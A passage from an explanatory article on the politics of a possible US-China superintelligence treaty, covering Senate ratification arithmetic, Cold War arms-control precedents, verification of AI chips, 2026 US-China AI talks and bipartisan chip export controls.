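| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 1988 | 83 | 0 | 56 | 27 to spare |
| INF Treaty, eliminating a class of American and Soviet missiles | 1988 | 93 | 5 | 66 | 27 to spare |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, on all nuclear explosions | 1999 | 48 | 51 | 66 | 18 short |
| New START, limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons | 2010 | 71 | 26 | 65 | 6 to spare |

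In 1988, a Senate controlled by Democrats approved two treaties sent by Ronald Reagan, a Republican famous for his hostility to the Soviet Union. They were the INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American chemical manufacturers also preferred a worldwide limit to one that bound only them. In 1999, only four Republicans voted for Bill Clinton's nuclear test ban treaty. Barack Obama won over 13 Republicans for New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, after promising to spend about $85 billion on the nuclear weapons complex over ten years. New START would have failed if seven of those Republicans had voted against it.

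Four treaties are too few to establish a trend, and verification was a harder problem for the test ban than for the Montreal Protocol. A polarised Senate can still approve treaties. In 2022 it voted 69 to 27 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol and 95 to 1 to admit Finland and Sweden to NATO. But the NATO vote strengthened an alliance against Russia, while a treaty on superintelligence would require the United States to accept limits in an agreement with a rival.

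With the seats the parties will hold in January 2027, a treaty that every Democrat supported would need 11 Republicans if all 100 senators voted. If Trump signed one and all 44 Republicans followed him, he would need 23 Democrats, who might be easier to find. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that presidents with a reputation for softness have to offer more than hawks do in return for the Senate's consent to arms control. Supporters of a treaty with China may therefore have their best chance under a Republican president, but Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

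### Agreements without a treaty vote

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require, for example by asking both chambers to approve an agreement as an ordinary law. In the next Senate, this would usually take four Republican votes instead of eleven. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, when the Senate vote of 61 to 38 would have been too few for a treaty.

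A president can also make an *executive agreement* on his own authority or give a political promise with no legal force. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political promise. That September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution rejecting it, two short of the 60 they needed, so Obama saved the deal with 42 votes. It would have had no chance as a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

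When a US president joins an international agreement without a Senate vote, the next president can withdraw without one too. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. Myrick points out that as it gets harder to find support in both parties for a treaty, presidents rely more on agreements of this kind, and the country looks less reliable.

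Treaties aren't permanent either. Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, without asking the Senate. But the United States had stayed in that treaty for 31 years, compared with less than three in the Iran deal. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko (2019) found that American treaties generally outlast agreements that Congress approves by ordinary law, though presidents may save the treaty process for promises they already expect to last. Legislators can also try to make leaving harder. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a new law.

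### What made Cold War agreements possible

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Cold War as a precedent, and the record largely supports them. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war while remaining enemies. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. Eight months after the crisis, in June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline.

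The US-Soviet hotline and the early nuclear treaties didn't stop the arms race. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986. Both sides already had the weapons and were trying to avoid using them, while a ban on superintelligence would have to stop everyone from building the first one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer parallel because it banned a whole class of weapons. But it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme after signing it.

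The successful agreements had several advantages, one of which was that nuclear weapons were fairly visible. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which is partly why the 1972 arms limits counted launchers. Large AI data centres are visible too, along with their power lines and cooling equipment, but a photograph can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A finished model is also a file that someone can copy.

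Both sides in the Cold War had exploded hydrogen bombs, so they had much the same picture of the danger. Trump and Xi both talk about keeping humans in control, but Trump calls AI "almost completely good". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war.

Finally, each government could check what the other was doing. This is partly possible for AI, because training the largest models requires thousands of specialised chips from a handful of factories, and governments could track those chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check the copies against the developer's account of the training. But rival governments would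 have to agree to let the inspectors in, and better algorithms may keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

AI today is therefore more like underground nuclear testing in 1963 than atmospheric testing. Outsiders can find the site, but they need inspectors to know what is happening there. Soviet leaders did not accept intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces until the late 1980s.

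### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held a first session in September as part of the trade talks.

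The US and Chinese governments then issued separate lists of what their leaders had agreed in Washington on 23–25 September. The White House list is in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and the Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both include a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", another session in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither commits anyone to limit what they build.

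The US and China don't agree on what to call the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list refers to AI throughout. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, despite its title.

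Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. At the White House, Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "is always under human control". On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he added that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

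Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA did not find this promise in any of the written statements from the talks. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, a broader aim that would be harder to check. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump also said he and Xi would create joint safeguards. However, a later president could drop an unwritten promise without withdrawing from a formal agreement.

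The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is the most practical result, but it depends on domestic law. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to share. An AI agent that broke into computers in either country would probably count. The FRONTIER Act would give the US government such reports, so the stalemate in Congress also limits what American officials could tell Beijing.

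So far, the US and China have held talks and promised a channel for communication, but they have not agreed on limits for AI. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks these modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because America leads but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai are more hopeful. They appeal to shared humanity, suggesting that the need to prevent AI risks may transcend the two countries' rivalry.

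### Would restraint cost America its lead?

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that the country couldn't have a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", WYSO reports. In June, Bessent had already called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Johnson's claim is plausible for a long pause that only Americans observed. The cost depends on how big the lead is and how much Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. If American companies were eight months ahead and stopped for a year while their rivals kept up full speed, they would end up four months behind. If half of the rivals' progress came from copying new American models, they would advance only six months in that year, and the Americans would still be two months ahead. (These numbers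 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with much confidence.)

The claim about China is much weaker against the other proposals in Congress. Audits, incident reports and off switches don't stop development. They may slow it, but anyone who opposes them because of China should estimate by how much. An American lead in chips would also survive a pause in training models. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, the United States could accept some delay, though not an unlimited one.

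If both countries kept to a pause, the American lead would stay the same. Johnson's objection would then come down to whether China would comply and whether anyone could tell. China has its own reason to object, because an equal pause would keep it in second place, and it might ask for something in return, such as access to better chips. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation before the September summit, Harding (2026) warned Trump not to trade strategic advantages, including those in technology, for "tactical stability". In Putnam's terms, such pressure shrinks the American win-set.

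### Why the parties agree about chips

Johnson and Jeffries took opposite sides on slowing AI down, but both wanted chip export limits in the annual defence bill.

Their agreement put them at odds with some of the administration's decisions. In December 2025, it had agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. A spying scandal involving Nvidia then increased the pressure for tighter controls, though China's foreign ministry called it a smear. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' ability to rent the chips in overseas data centres. One proposal for the defence bill, an updated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced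 chips to China and remote access to them.

Chip controls suit both parties because most of the burden falls on a foreign rival and a few companies. Legislators who want America to stay ahead can support them to protect its lead, and those who fear a runaway system can support them because they leave fewer competitors able to build one. The two groups disagree about slowing American development, which the first sees as giving up that lead. Mentioning China therefore helps win votes for restricting Chinese AI but makes it harder to pass limits on American AI. This fits Myrick's observation that Congress still cooperates across party lines on sanctions, defence and technological competition.

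Domestic agreement on chip export controls could help or hinder a later agreement with China. A president could offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, but a permanent ban in law would prevent this unless Congress voted again. The controls may also produce some of the tools a treaty would need. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and inspectors would also need to verify chip locations to count each country's computing power. China would probably find such checks easier to accept if they applied to American data centres too.
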